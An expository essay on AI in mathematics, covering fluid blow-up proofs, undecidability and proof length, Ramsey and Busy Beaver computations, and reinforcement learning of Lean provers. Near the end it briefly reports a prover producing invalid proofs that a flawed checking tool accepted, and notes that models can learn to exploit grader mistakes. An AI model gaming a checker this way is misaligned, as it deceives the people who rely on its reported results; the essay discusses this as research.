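In *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025), Yongji Wang, Buckmaster, Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, searched directly for stationary profiles in rescaled variables instead of using simulation. In these variables, an unstable profile satisfies its equation just as exactly as a stable one. A neural network represented the profile, taking a position as input and giving the values of the flow there. Training adjusted the network and the unknown rate of blow-up together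 to make the residual as small as possible at many sample points. The researchers built known symmetries into the network, used an unusually precise optimisation method, and in some cases trained a second network to correct the first one's remaining error.

They found new families of unstable profiles for several fluid equations, including the Euler equations with a wall, and noticed a simple formula that relates the blow-up rate to the number of ways in which a profile is unstable. For some profiles the residual was close to the limit of ordinary floating-point arithmetic. These discoveries were numerical and guided by human choices about equations, coordinates and symmetries. They gave no interval bounds for the new profiles, though they judged the most accurate ones good enough to start a computer-assisted proof. Quanta Magazine's *Using AI, Mathematicians Find Hidden Glitches in Fluid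 Equations* (2026) therefore calls the profiles candidates.

### Did the blow-up proofs of 2026 need rigorous numerics?

In June 2026, *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) reported new results that challenged AI's promise on these problems and suggested "a more human path forward". By then, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years on an approach that uses no computers. Most of the proofs that AI helped produce in September followed their approach or a related one.

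*A gentle introduction to the vortex layer cascade method* (Córdoba, Fuentes-Mesa and Martínez-Zoroa, 2026) explains the method using a one-dimensional model. The construction starts with a smooth background flow that stretches the fluid near the origin at a rate a(t), then adds a tiny, rapidly oscillating layer there. To a good approximation, the background multiplies the layer's width and height by the same factor, the exponential of a(t) integrated over time. If a = 10 for one unit of time, that factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The layer outgrows the background, becomes the main part of a new background, and amplifies a still smaller layer more quickly. Infinitely many layers fit into a finite time, by the end of which the stretching rate becomes infinite. Tao (2026) notes that in the version for real fluid equations, the fine waves barely affect the coarse flow, which helps control the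 process.

This method fits problems in which an outside force acts on the fluid. As OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* explains, one can choose any flow and define the force as whatever balances the equation. The residual then becomes the force, so nobody has to prove that an exact solution lies nearby. The difficulty is keeping the force smooth while the velocity becomes infinite. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge did this for three fluid models, including the Euler equations and the system in *Blowup for the Boussinesq Equations with Smooth Forcing*.

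OpenAI used AI agents to do it for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity, and this led to a dispute over credit. The flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and narrows into a column. On its own, it would need an infinite force in a ring around the column, so the proof adds small oscillating pulses whose average transport of momentum cancels the infinite part. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI calls the proof analytical. The agents could run code, and experiments may have helped them find the construction, but the argument the paper outlines does not use interval bounds.

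Numerics are not always necessary when there is no outside force, either. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* is about a fluid with no walls or outside force. The paper adds small oscillations one after another, as in the layer method, but corrects each one until the flow satisfies the equations exactly.

Some of these proofs still use fixed points. In *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, Lei and Ren (2026) find the corrections to OpenAI's flow as the fixed point of a map with a constant term, a linear term and a quadratic term. This argument is very similar to the test for √2. Lei and Ren can make the troublesome terms as small as they like by working at finer scales, so they never need to know the actual size of most constants. But Chen and Hou had a single numerical profile with a definite residual, so they had to check whether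 particular numbers were small enough, which interval arithmetic is good at.

The proof that Alpöge and Buckmaster released on 20 November 2026, for Navier–Stokes without any outside force, again relies on numerical computation. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes its strategy as one of the expected ones: build an approximate solution numerically, then use rigorous perturbation theory to turn it into an exact one. The approximate solution is discretely self-similar, meaning it repeats the same pattern at a sequence of smaller scales. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Lean library of about 600,000 lines assumes that a suitable profile exists. Lean has thus checked the step from the profile to the blow-up. The existence of the profile depends on numerical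 data and a separate 128-bit interval calculation. Neither the data nor the calculation was public on 21 November, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also lists the numerical part as unreleased.

Rigorous numerics also helped show that some starting flows have more than one possible future under the Navier–Stokes equations. *On the non-uniqueness of solutions of the axi-symmetric swirl-free Navier-Stokes equations, II* (2026) uses a flow that spreads out from the starting time while keeping its shape. In rescaled variables, this flow is stationary but unstable. A growing disturbance shrinks to nothing when traced back to the starting time, so the disturbed and undisturbed flows begin identically and then differ.

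### Do such proofs explain anything?

Ian Stewart complained that the proof of the four colour theorem doesn't explain the theorem. His complaint also applies to a long list of computer-checked inequalities. *Asymptotically self-similar finite-time blowups of the generalized Constantin–Lax–Majda model* (2026) makes a milder complaint about Chen, Hou and Huang's proof for a one-dimensional model of the flow at the wall, which it considers hard for most readers to digest and reproduce. It replaces that proof with a purely analytic one.

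The usual reply is that numerical work often reveals the mechanism that people then prove. The history of the wall supports this. Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that the 2013 work was "the first really serious claim of singularity", and that work gave mathematicians a place, a symmetry and a shape to study. In the one-dimensional model, an earlier analytic construction had also produced the profile, but it lacked the accurate estimates the computer supplied, so it offered no easy way to prove stability. The analytic proof came four years after the computer-assisted one.

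This reply is a much better defense of numerical exploration than of interval bounds, which usually come after the mechanism is known. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa also found a mechanism without any simulation. But an analytic proof isn't necessarily easier to learn from. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", and the two spent weeks trying to make it readable. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is more than 160 pages long. Lei and Ren wrote a two-part exposition of it before producing a simplified version, which is still well over 100 pages.

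## Undecidability, proof length and searches without known shortcuts

Nobody knows whether the Navier–Stokes theorem that Lei and Ren proved has a ten-page proof, and such questions about a particular theorem are usually too hard to answer. But logicians and computer scientists have proved several general limits on what any reasoner, human or AI, can prove and how quickly. Most of these limits concern the worst cases in an infinite family of problems, so most of the problems that people meet in that family may still be easy.

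### Questions that the axioms leave open

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Then someone could write a program D that runs H on D's own code, halts if H outputs "runs forever", and runs forever if H outputs "halts". Either output would be wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

This implies a version of Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931. If a program can list a system's axioms and the system proves only true statements, the system must leave open some questions about whether a program halts. Otherwise a computer could answer every such question by searching through all possible proofs, which would make it H, and H cannot exist. The usual form of the theorem assumes only that the system is consistent and includes some basic arithmetic. Gödel's second theorem is that such a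 system cannot prove its own consistency.

Thinking faster doesn't get around incompleteness. A reasoner can adopt a statement the axioms leave undecided as a new axiom, but needs some reason to believe it, and the enlarged system leaves other statements undecided. Still, incompleteness rarely seems to hold mathematicians up. In 1977 Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found a true and fairly natural statement about colourings that Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers, cannot prove. Slightly stronger axioms prove it, and most mathematicians already work in set theory, which is far stronger than Peano arithmetic.

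### How new axioms shorten proofs

Incompleteness also affects proof length. Consider the statement "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols", where a googolplex is 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰. If it had such a proof, Peano arithmetic would have proved a false statement. So it has none, and is therefore true. Peano arithmetic can also prove it, by listing every string of fewer than a googolplex symbols and checking that none is a proof of it. Its shortest proof there is therefore at least a googolplex symbols long. But the argument that it is true takes only a few lines, and becomes a formal proof if we add the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

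Gödel announced the general result, his speed-up theorem, in 1936. A stronger system can shorten some proofs by more than any fixed computable function allows. A later argument for this is surprisingly short:

1. Let T be a consistent system containing basic arithmetic, and let A be a statement that T leaves open. The stronger system is T with A as an extra axiom.
2. For any statement B, the stronger system has a very short proof of "A or B", because A is an axiom.
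3. Suppose a computable function f limited how much longer the shortest proof in T could be, for every theorem of T. Then a program could decide whether T proves "A or B" by trying every proof up to the length that f allows.
4. T proves "A or B" exactly when T together with "not A" proves B. So the program could decide what follows from T and "not A", which is also a consistent system containing arithmetic. No program can do that, so f does not exist.

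The theorem doesn't identify which axioms to add, or whether they would shorten the proofs of theorems people want. Harvey Friedman found less artificial examples. One concerns sequences of trees (branching diagrams) in which the kth tree has at most k + 10 points. Peano arithmetic can prove that every long enough sequence of this kind contains a tree that fits inside a later one, but its shortest proof has more symbols than a tower of a thousand 2s, each the exponent of the one below. In a stronger system that also has axioms about sets of numbers, the proof is short.

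### Finding a proof of bounded length

A mathematician who wants a proof short enough to write down faces a different problem, which is to decide whether a given statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols. A program can always do this by trying every string, but with 50 symbols and n = 1,000 there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings. Checking a single proposed proof is quick, which puts the problem in NP, the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. This means a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which here includes n itself. P is the class of problems a program can solve in polynomial time. Whether P = NP is the best-known open question in computer science.

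If P = NP, some program could find proofs about as easily as other programs check them, in this rough sense. It would test whether some proof of at most n symbols begins with the first symbol of the alphabet, then try the second symbol, and so on until the answer is yes. It would then fix that symbol and move to the next position. With an alphabet of 50 symbols and n = 1,000, it would need at most about 50,000 tests, each of which is a problem in NP. Gödel raised essentially this possibility in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. He thought that if the running time grew only like n or n², a machine could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms.

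Even then, the machine could not prove or disprove statements that the axioms leave undecided, or write out proofs that are a googolplex symbols long. Someone would still have to decide which statements are worth proving. The running time might also grow like n¹⁰⁰, which is polynomial but too slow to be practical.

Most computer scientists expect that P ≠ NP. This would mean that every fast method fails on some cases, but it would not show that any particular theorem is hard to prove. SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true, already handle formulas from chip design with millions of variables, although every known method takes exponential time on the worst formulas. Typical cases could be easy even if P ≠ NP.

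P versus NP was still open in late 2026. The AI-written proofs that VP differs from VNP, which is an algebraic counterpart of the problem, do not settle it. In a comment under the September post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that a proof will have to be surprising "because the usual tools won't work". Another commenter suggested that AI agents did well on Navier–Stokes because people had already found a promising path, and that nobody has one for P versus NP.

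### A theorem about pigeons

Researchers have proved that some simple truths have no short proof in a particular system. The clearest case is the pigeonhole principle, that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have a separate hole if there are only n holes. To prove it in a system called resolution, one assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction. The assumptions are that each pigeon is in hole 1 or hole 2 or … or hole n, and that no two pigeons share a hole. The only rule combines two statements that disagree about one fact and drops that fact. For example, with two holes, one might have

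- pigeon 1 is in hole 1 or in hole 2;
- pigeon 1 is not in hole 1, or pigeon 2 is not in hole 1.

These give "pigeon 1 is in hole 2, or pigeon 2 is not in hole 1". In 1985 Armin Haken, a son of Wolfgang Haken, proved that the number of steps in even the shortest resolution proof of the principle grows exponentially with n. The theorem covers all possible resolution proofs, so neither a faster computer nor a cleverer search can find a short one.

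Stephen Cook had shown in 1976 that the pigeonhole principle has a short proof if one may define new terms. The proof assumes that n + 1 pigeons fit in n holes without sharing, then removes the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in the last hole, it moves to the hole that the last pigeon occupied. This leaves n pigeons in n − 1 holes, still without sharing. Repeating the step eventually leaves two pigeons in one hole, which contradicts the assumption. Each step only requires defining the new arrangement in terms of the old one, and the total length of the proof grows polynomially. Haken's theorem therefore limits reasoners who cannot introduce definitions, but mathematicians introduce them all the time. Proving that every possible system needs very long proofs for some truths of propositional logic would also prove that P ≠ NP, which nobody has done.

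### Ramsey numbers

Finding the Ramsey number R(5,5) involves a finite number of cases, but too many to check one by one. R(5,5) is the smallest number of points for which every colouring of the lines between them in red and blue contains five points joined entirely by lines of one colour. Geoffrey Exoo found a colouring of 42 points without such a set in 1989, so R(5,5) is at least 43. To prove that it is exactly 43, one has to show that every colouring of 43 points contains such a set. There are 43 × 42 / 2 = 903 lines and so 2⁹⁰³ colourings, or about 10²⁷². Many of these differ only in the numbering of the points, but dividing by all 43! orderings still leaves more than 10²¹⁹. A computer that tested 10¹⁸ colourings a second would need over 10²⁰¹ seconds.

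A little theory removes almost all of this work. Suppose a colouring has no five points all joined in one colour, and choose any point. Its red neighbours cannot include four points all joined in red, because those four and the chosen point would make five. They also cannot include five points all joined in blue. Since R(4,5) = 25, the chosen point has at most 24 red neighbours and, by the same argument with the colours swapped, at most 24 blue ones. The colouring therefore has at most 49 points, so R(5,5) ≤ 50.

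Lowering the upper bound from 50 to 46 took far more work. Angeltveit and McKay (2024), in *R(5,5) ≤ 46*, assume that a good colouring of 46 points exists and look at how the neighbours of each point are joined. The number of possible arrangements was estimated earlier at 5.5 × 10¹⁷ for sets of 21 neighbours alone. However, a counting identity requires a certain sum over all the points to be zero, and each point adds at least 1 to it unless the lines around that point are unusually dense in one colour. Some points must therefore have surroundings this dense, and only about 376,000 arrangements qualify. The programs then tried to fit pairs of these together and extend them, and showed that no good colouring of 46 points exists.

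The calculation took about 30 years of processor time. McKay repeated it with separately written programs and mostly different methods, which took about another 50 years of processor time. Angeltveit and McKay chose different methods because two programmers who implement the same algorithm tend to make mistakes in the same places.

Radziszowski's survey *Small Ramsey Numbers* (1994), last revised in April 2026, still puts R(5,5) between 43 and 46. Most specialists believe the answer is 43. Angeltveit and McKay (2017), in *R(5,5) ≤ 48*, explain that extensive searches have failed to find a good colouring of 43 points. There are 656 known good colourings of 42 points, and any others would have to be quite different, sharing no 37-point part with any of the 656. If the blue set may lack one of its ten lines, the answer is exactly 30, according to *An exact value for the Ramsey number R(K₅, K₅₋ₑ)*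 (2026).

AI has done better at raising lower bounds, which requires only a single colouring. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, used AlphaEvolve to raise nine of them, mostly by 1 to 6. In October, Cremer (2026), in *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers*, reported that an OpenAI coding agent under his guidance had raised the bound for R(8,10) from 343 to 345. The agent's program started with a published colouring of 342 points and added a copy of one point, which created 10,146 forbidden sets. In four runs totalling about half an hour, the program changed colours until no forbidden sets were left. Adding the next point took longer. A program can check the final colouring exhaustively in about five seconds. But the best upper bound for R(8,10) is 4,402, and lowering it to 345 would mean proving that every colouring of 345 points contains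 a forbidden set.

### Proofs measured in terabytes

SAT solvers can sometimes rule out every colouring. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied red and blue colourings of the whole numbers in which no solution of a² + b² = c² has all three numbers in one colour. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The larger set has about 10²³⁵⁵ colourings, so they divided the problem into about a million parts, and solvers ruled out whole groups of colourings at a time. The run took two days on 800 processors and produced a 200-terabyte proof.

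Heule's next result was the fifth Schur number, the largest n for which the numbers from 1 to n can be coloured with five colours so that no solution of a + b = c has all its numbers in one colour, where a and b can be equal. With two colours, if 1 is red, then 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2. So 4 must be red, because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue, because 1 + 3 = 4. Now 5 can be neither colour, because 1 + 4 = 5 and 2 + 3 = 5. So the limit for two colours is 4, and the proof takes a few lines. For five colours the limit is 160, as Heule announced in 2017, and the proof takes up two petabytes. A formally verified program checked it.

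These are the sizes of the proofs that the solvers found, and nobody has shown that shorter ones don't exist. The proofs may be long partly because of the solvers' method. Solvers rely mainly on steps like those of resolution, and Haken's theorem shows that resolution needs exponentially long proofs even for the pigeonhole principle, the simple fact that n + 1 pigeons can't fit into n holes with at most one pigeon in each.

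### The fifth and sixth Busy Beaver numbers

A Turing machine, in the simple form used here, reads and writes 0s and 1s on an endless tape. At each step, its current state and the symbol in front of it determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The Busy Beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that any machine with n states takes before halting, starting from a tape of all 0s. Anyone who knew S(n) could run an n-state machine from that tape for S(n) steps and, if it had not halted by then, know that it never would. So no program can compute S(n) for every n, but people can still work out individual values.

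The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that this was the record meant showing that every other five-state machine either halts within that many steps or never halts. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group of mostly non-academic volunteers, who had worked together online since 2022, finished the proof in 2024. There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines, but most have instructions that they never reach or are copies of another machine with the states renamed. Excluding these left 181,385,789 machines to check.

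Running a machine can show that it halts, but not that it runs forever. One of the machines enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. The volunteers therefore wrote programs that look for a reason why a machine cannot halt. Most of these programs search for a set of tape patterns that includes the starting one but none on which the machine halts, and that no step of the machine leads out of. All the programs failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. The whole argument, including the enumeration of the machines, is a formal proof in Coq, now called Rocq. Checking it took about 13 hours on a laptop at first, and later about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. The volunteers had needed two years to find the methods, so computing time did not hold them up.

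Larger machines can encode famous problems. A 25-state machine halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and a 744-state machine halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. If ZF is consistent, this machine never halts, but ZF cannot prove that it never halts and so cannot prove the value of S(748). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has conjectured that ZF cannot prove even the value of S(20).

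S(6) was still unsolved in November 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) reports that its known lower bound is too large for anyone to physically write out in ordinary notation. BusyBeaverWiki listed 1,303 undecided machines on 30 October, or 608 counting equivalent ones once. The enumeration contains about 33 billion six-state machines, so only about four in 100 million are undecided. Most six-state machines are therefore easy to decide by known methods, but S(6) depends on all of them. According to the wiki, AI has helped much more with the remaining machines than it did with the five-state problem.

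One of the hardest is Antihydra. It starts with 8 and repeatedly replaces an even number x with 3x/2 and an odd one with (3x − 1)/2, so the sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra halts only if at some point the sequence has had more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If the numbers behave like coin tosses, the chance of this is now less than 1 in 10²²⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. But nobody can prove that it won't happen, and the problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously difficult question about a similar rule.

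Blanchard and colleagues predict, half in jest, that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). Similar predictions have been wrong before. In 1963 Tibor Radó, who invented the problem, called S(4) "entirely hopeless at present", and in 1990 Allen Brady, who had determined S(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5).

### Computational irreducibility

In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the term computational irreducibility for a process whose outcome nobody can find faster than by running it. Some limits on shortcuts are theorems. Turing proved that no general method can predict whether programs halt. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that programs given more time can solve problems that no program can solve in substantially less. For example, some problems can be solved in about n³ steps but not in n², where n is the length of the input.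 Matthew Cook showed that Rule 110, which updates each cell in a row of black and white cells based only on that cell and its two neighbours, can carry out any computation, so some questions about its long-term behaviour are undecidable.

Wolfram also holds that most processes that don't look simple are irreducible. This is a conjecture that doesn't follow from the theorems. A system that can carry out any computation can also carry out easy ones, and a theorem about all programs leaves open how many of the interesting ones have shortcuts. Irreducibility is also hard to establish for a particular process, because one has to exclude every possible shortcut, including those nobody has thought of. The formula that Bailey, Borwein and Plouffe found for distant digits of π was a shortcut of that kind. The 744-state machine for the Riemann hypothesis is a more extreme case. Running it for any length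 of time could not have shown that it never halts, but the proof of the hypothesis does.

### Must acceleration stall?

Mathematics contains intractable problems, but progress need not stall soon even if reasoners get faster, because mathematicians choose their problems. Few of them need to know the Ramsey number R(5,5), for example. Many specialists cared more about the general upper bound on R(k,k) for large k, which Marcelo Campos, Simon Griffiths, Robert Morris and Julian Sahasrabudhe greatly improved in 2023 with a new argument rather than an exhaustive search.

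The number of provable statements is no guide either. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, show that it grows doubly exponentially with the number of layers of deduction. Starting with 10 statements and joining every pair with "and" at each stage gives roughly 100 statements after one stage, 10,000 after two and 10³² after five. Few of these would interest anyone. The three researchers take this growth to suggest that people will always have unexplored directions, even alongside AI.

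New concepts can also make a search much shorter. If a proof has n steps and a reasoner has b plausible options at each one, a blind search may have to try bⁿ sequences. With b = 10, a trillion attempts are enough for 12 steps, and a thousand times more computing adds only three. If better judgement reduces b to 2, a trillion attempts reach almost 40 steps. If someone also guesses a useful statement halfway through a 40-step proof, two searches of 20 steps take about two million attempts in total. Cook's rearrangement of the pigeons helped in a similar way. Whether progress stalls depends on how easily people or machines find such ideas, and the theorems about worst cases don't settle that.

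Nobody knows what share of the theorems people want have short proofs or useful intermediate results that someone could guess, and this weakens the reply. If most of them do, faster reasoning could produce new theorems for a long time. If few do, the supply could run out, and the calculation above suggests that even a large increase in computing power would then add little.

The existing record is a poor guide to this share. In July 2026 OpenAI used its model GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, open for more than half a century. The conjecture is that any network that stays connected when any one link is removed has a collection of loops that uses every link exactly twice. Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, quotes the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon, who found the proof surprisingly short. But a search is most likely to find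 short proofs, and an open problem whose shortest proof is hopelessly long may look the same as one that needs a single good idea.

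## Experiments in training AI with proof checkers

Choosing better steps to try can extend a proof search further than a large increase in computing power. Researchers train AI models to choose better through reinforcement learning. A model attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to produce attempts like those that earned a reward, so a person or a program has to grade the attempts.

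### Grading proofs by machine

People can grade proofs, but they are slow and expensive, and they can miss a gap in a fluent argument. A program can cheaply compare a model's final answer with the known one, but a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and many theorems have no numerical answer to compare. Lean checks the whole argument automatically, and fluent wording doesn't affect the result.

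*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares finding answers with proving them, using 15 problems from recent rounds of the AIME, an American school competition. DeepSeek's general model found the right answer to 8 of the problems. Its specialised prover, which received the answers and had to write formal proofs, proved 6.

Lean's acceptance of a proof is reliable only if the kernel has checked it. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a small prover whose interactive tool did not, at the time, pass each step to the kernel. The prover found 12 invalid proofs that the tool accepted. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward, so a flaw like this can train a model to produce invalid proofs that exploit it.

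### How AlphaProof learned

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, is the best-documented large experiment of this kind. It started as a language model trained on existing text. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which tested a slightly updated version, reports that it has 3 billion parameters, small for a language model.

The team first needed problems written in Lean, but very few existed. It therefore trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Ju and Dong report that this produced about 80 million formal statements. A translation that changed a problem's meaning could still be useful, because AlphaProof tried to disprove statements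 as well as prove them.

AlphaProof then searched for proofs. Kripner and Straka, who follow its method closely, explain how such a search works. The model looks at what remains to be proved and proposes several tactics. Lean runs each one and rejects those that fail. Some tactics split the problem. To prove that n × m = 0 exactly when n = 0 or m = 0, for example, one can treat each number as either zero or positive, which leaves four separate cases that the search can work on in any order. The model also estimates how many steps each case still needs, so the search can concentrate on promising tactics while occasionally trying neglected ones. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, chose its moves in much the same way.

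In Kripner and Straka's version, a finished proof earns minus d points, where d is the number of steps in its longest branch, so a proof with a d of 3 scores higher than one with a d of 10. Because only the longest branch counts, the score favours tactics that split a problem into several easy cases over tactics that leave one hard case.

AlphaProof learned from every proof that Lean verified, and the improved model then searched for more proofs. The choice of problems matters in this kind of training. Kripner and Straka's program gives less weight to theorems that the model always proves or has never proved, so the model practises mostly on problems it can sometimes solve.

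For a very hard problem, AlphaProof generated variants and trained on those while still attempting the original. During the Olympiad it continued until it found a full solution, which took up to three days. Kripner and Straka list the computing that the team reported, in days of work by one TPU, Google's AI chip:

| Stage | TPU-days |
|---|---|
| Initial training | 10 |
| Translating problems | 100,000 |
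| Reinforcement learning | 80,000 |
| Extra training for one hard problem | 500 |

Translating the problems took more computing than the main reinforcement learning. The extra training also took far more computing than searching. In *Formal Conjectures*, a search with 16,000 simulations took about 0.8 TPU-hours, so 500 TPU-days would be enough for about 15,000 such searches.

### Later training experiments

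DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released in April 2025, learned partly from problems that another model had broken into pieces. DeepSeek's general model wrote an outline of a proof in Lean, marking each missing step with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for an unfinished proof. A much smaller prover tried to fill the gaps, and for some problems that it could not solve whole, it filled every one. Ren and colleagues combined these finished proofs with the general model's plain-language reasoning and used hundreds of the resulting examples to train the large prover. In each round of the reinforcement learning that followed, the large prover wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems, and each proof scored 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not.

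Ren and colleagues compared two modes of the large model, one that wrote Lean immediately and one that reasoned in words first. They tested both on 244 problems from MiniF2F, a collection of school-competition and undergraduate problems. With 32 attempts per problem, reasoning first raised the score from 73.8% to 82.4%. It used about nine times as many tokens per attempt, but this does not explain the gain, because writing Lean immediately reached only 76.7% even with 1,024 attempts, which used more tokens in total than 32 attempts with reasoning. However, the reasoning mode had received additional reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not separate the effect of reasoning from that of more training.

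ByteDance's next prover used Lean throughout its work instead of only at the end. In *Seed-Prover 1.5*, Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a model to submit one lemma at a time and keep those that Lean accepted. The model could also search Mathlib and run Python programs. It received a reward of 1 for a complete proof and −1 for a failure. Over more than a thousand training steps, the share of training problems it solved rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while the average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10.

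The baseline was the company's previous system, Seed-Prover 1.0, at its medium setting. The comparison used PutnamBench, which collects problems from the main undergraduate competition in the United States and Canada, and two more advanced sets of 100 problems each, FATE-H and FATE-X. FATE-H is roughly at graduate level, and FATE-X is at the level of PhD qualifying exams or beyond.

| System | PutnamBench (660) | FATE-H (100) | FATE-X (100) |
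|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Prover 1.0 | 331 | 35 | 9 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, trained prover alone | 359 | 57 | 10 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, full system | 580 | 80 | 33 |

The trained prover did better than the old system with much less computing, but it solved only one more of the hardest problems. Most of the later gains came from the full system, in which a second model writes a proof in plain language, a third turns it into a Lean outline, and the trained prover works on the gaps. If the prover gets stuck on a gap, the system breaks that gap down in turn. The full system also searches for much longer, so the increase from 359 to 580 does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning.

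Other researchers have used one model to invent problems for another. In STP, by Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma, a "conjecturer" proposes statements just beyond the prover's current ability, and the prover practises on these as well as on the original problems. *Bourbaki* (2025) contrasts this with Goedel-Prover, whose developers obtained more training problems by translating them automatically. Both systems use 7-billion-parameter models. Ren and colleagues report that, with 25,600 attempts per problem, STP solved 67.6% of the MiniF2F test problems and Goedel-Prover 64.7%. The systems also differ in other ways, so the 2.9-point gap is only weak evidence that inventing problems works better than translating them.

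*CompassPlay* (2026) describes a better-controlled experiment. All its versions start with the same models and try to prove the same 3,323 theorems, but they differ in how they reward the inventor. In the baseline, the inventor does not learn. One alternative rewards it for problems that the prover often fails. Another rewards it when training on the invented problem would adjust the prover in the same direction as training on a verified proof of a related target theorem. This last reward is a sensible measure of whether a problem is useful practice, but the researchers ran each version only once, so small differences between versions could be due to chance.

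### General models overtake the specialists

By October 2026, general models that reason in plain language had overtaken these specialised provers on formal benchmarks. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran several such models in a simple loop. The model edits a Lean file, receives any errors after each edit, and can search Mathlib or test part of a proof. If its submitted proof fails the final check, or it works too long without submitting one, it gets a summary of its progress and continues until it succeeds or reaches a spending limit.

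In this loop, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 of the 100 FATE-X problems. The best earlier result that Moalla and colleagues cite for a specialised prover is 34, by Leanstral 1.5. On 100 formal statements of already settled research conjectures, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78 and AlphaProof 50. AlphaProof was at a disadvantage because it was tested without the extra training on each problem. Even so, DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive general model, matched its score with a limit of about 30 cents per problem.

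PutnamBench has become too easy to distinguish the best systems. GPT-5.5 solved 670 of its 672 problems in one run each and the other two after more attempts. Aleph Prover, a more elaborate system, had also solved all 672, but at an estimated cost of $74 per problem, compared with about $18 for GPT-5.5. Elaborate workflows still have some advantages. On a set of 23 graduate-level theorems, MerLean, which assigns different tasks to different agents, solved one more than h1 when both used Claude Opus 4.7. With newer models, h1 solved more than MerLean had with Opus 4.7.

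These results do not show that training with proof checkers is obsolete, because the training of general models may include a great deal of Lean. Companies disclose little about it. The models also rely on Lean while they work. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63 of the FATE-X problems in Anthropic's standard coding tool, 73 with Moalla and colleagues' Lean tools, and 83 in their full loop. Since the model stayed the same, the gain came from giving it better access to Lean and making it continue after failures.

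### When there is nothing to learn from

Lean can check as many proofs as people are willing to pay for, but many of the results don't help train a model. DeepSeek's training method compares the 32 attempts at a problem with one another. If they all fail, they all score 0, and the method has no basis for favoring any of them. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, the chance that all 32 fail is about 99.7%. Theorems that the model always proves don't help either, because every attempt scores 1.

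Ren and colleagues therefore trained only on problems that were difficult but solvable for their starting model. ByteDance's researchers also removed problems that their starting model solved too easily or could not solve in any of the ways they tried. This selection makes training efficient, but it excludes the problems mathematicians would most want help with. The remaining problems also become too easy as the model improves. By the end of the ByteDance run, the model was solving nearly 90% of its training problems, leaving relatively few failures to learn from.

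Breaking a theorem into lemmas helps because it gives partial credit. If a proof needs five lemmas and the model can prove only four, the whole attempt scores 0, but treating the lemmas as separate problems yields four successes. DeepSeek's general model and its small prover, working together in this way, solved 90.2% of the MiniF2F problems reserved for development, compared with 91.0% for the large model after all its training. But a person or a model still has to find useful lemmas, and a single false one can make an outline worthless.

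ByteDance's researchers used a learned grader to judge outlines. A language model tries to prove or refute each lemma in words, and the outline fails if any lemma is false. A language model then rates the outline, based partly on whether the lemmas are easier than the original theorem. To earn a reward, an outline must contain at least three lemmas, compile in Lean and score at least 0.7. A model could learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. But Lean still checks the finished proof, so a bad grade can waste effort but can't get a false theorem accepted. AlphaProof also learns to estimate how many steps remain, and these estimates provide a kind of partial credit during a search.

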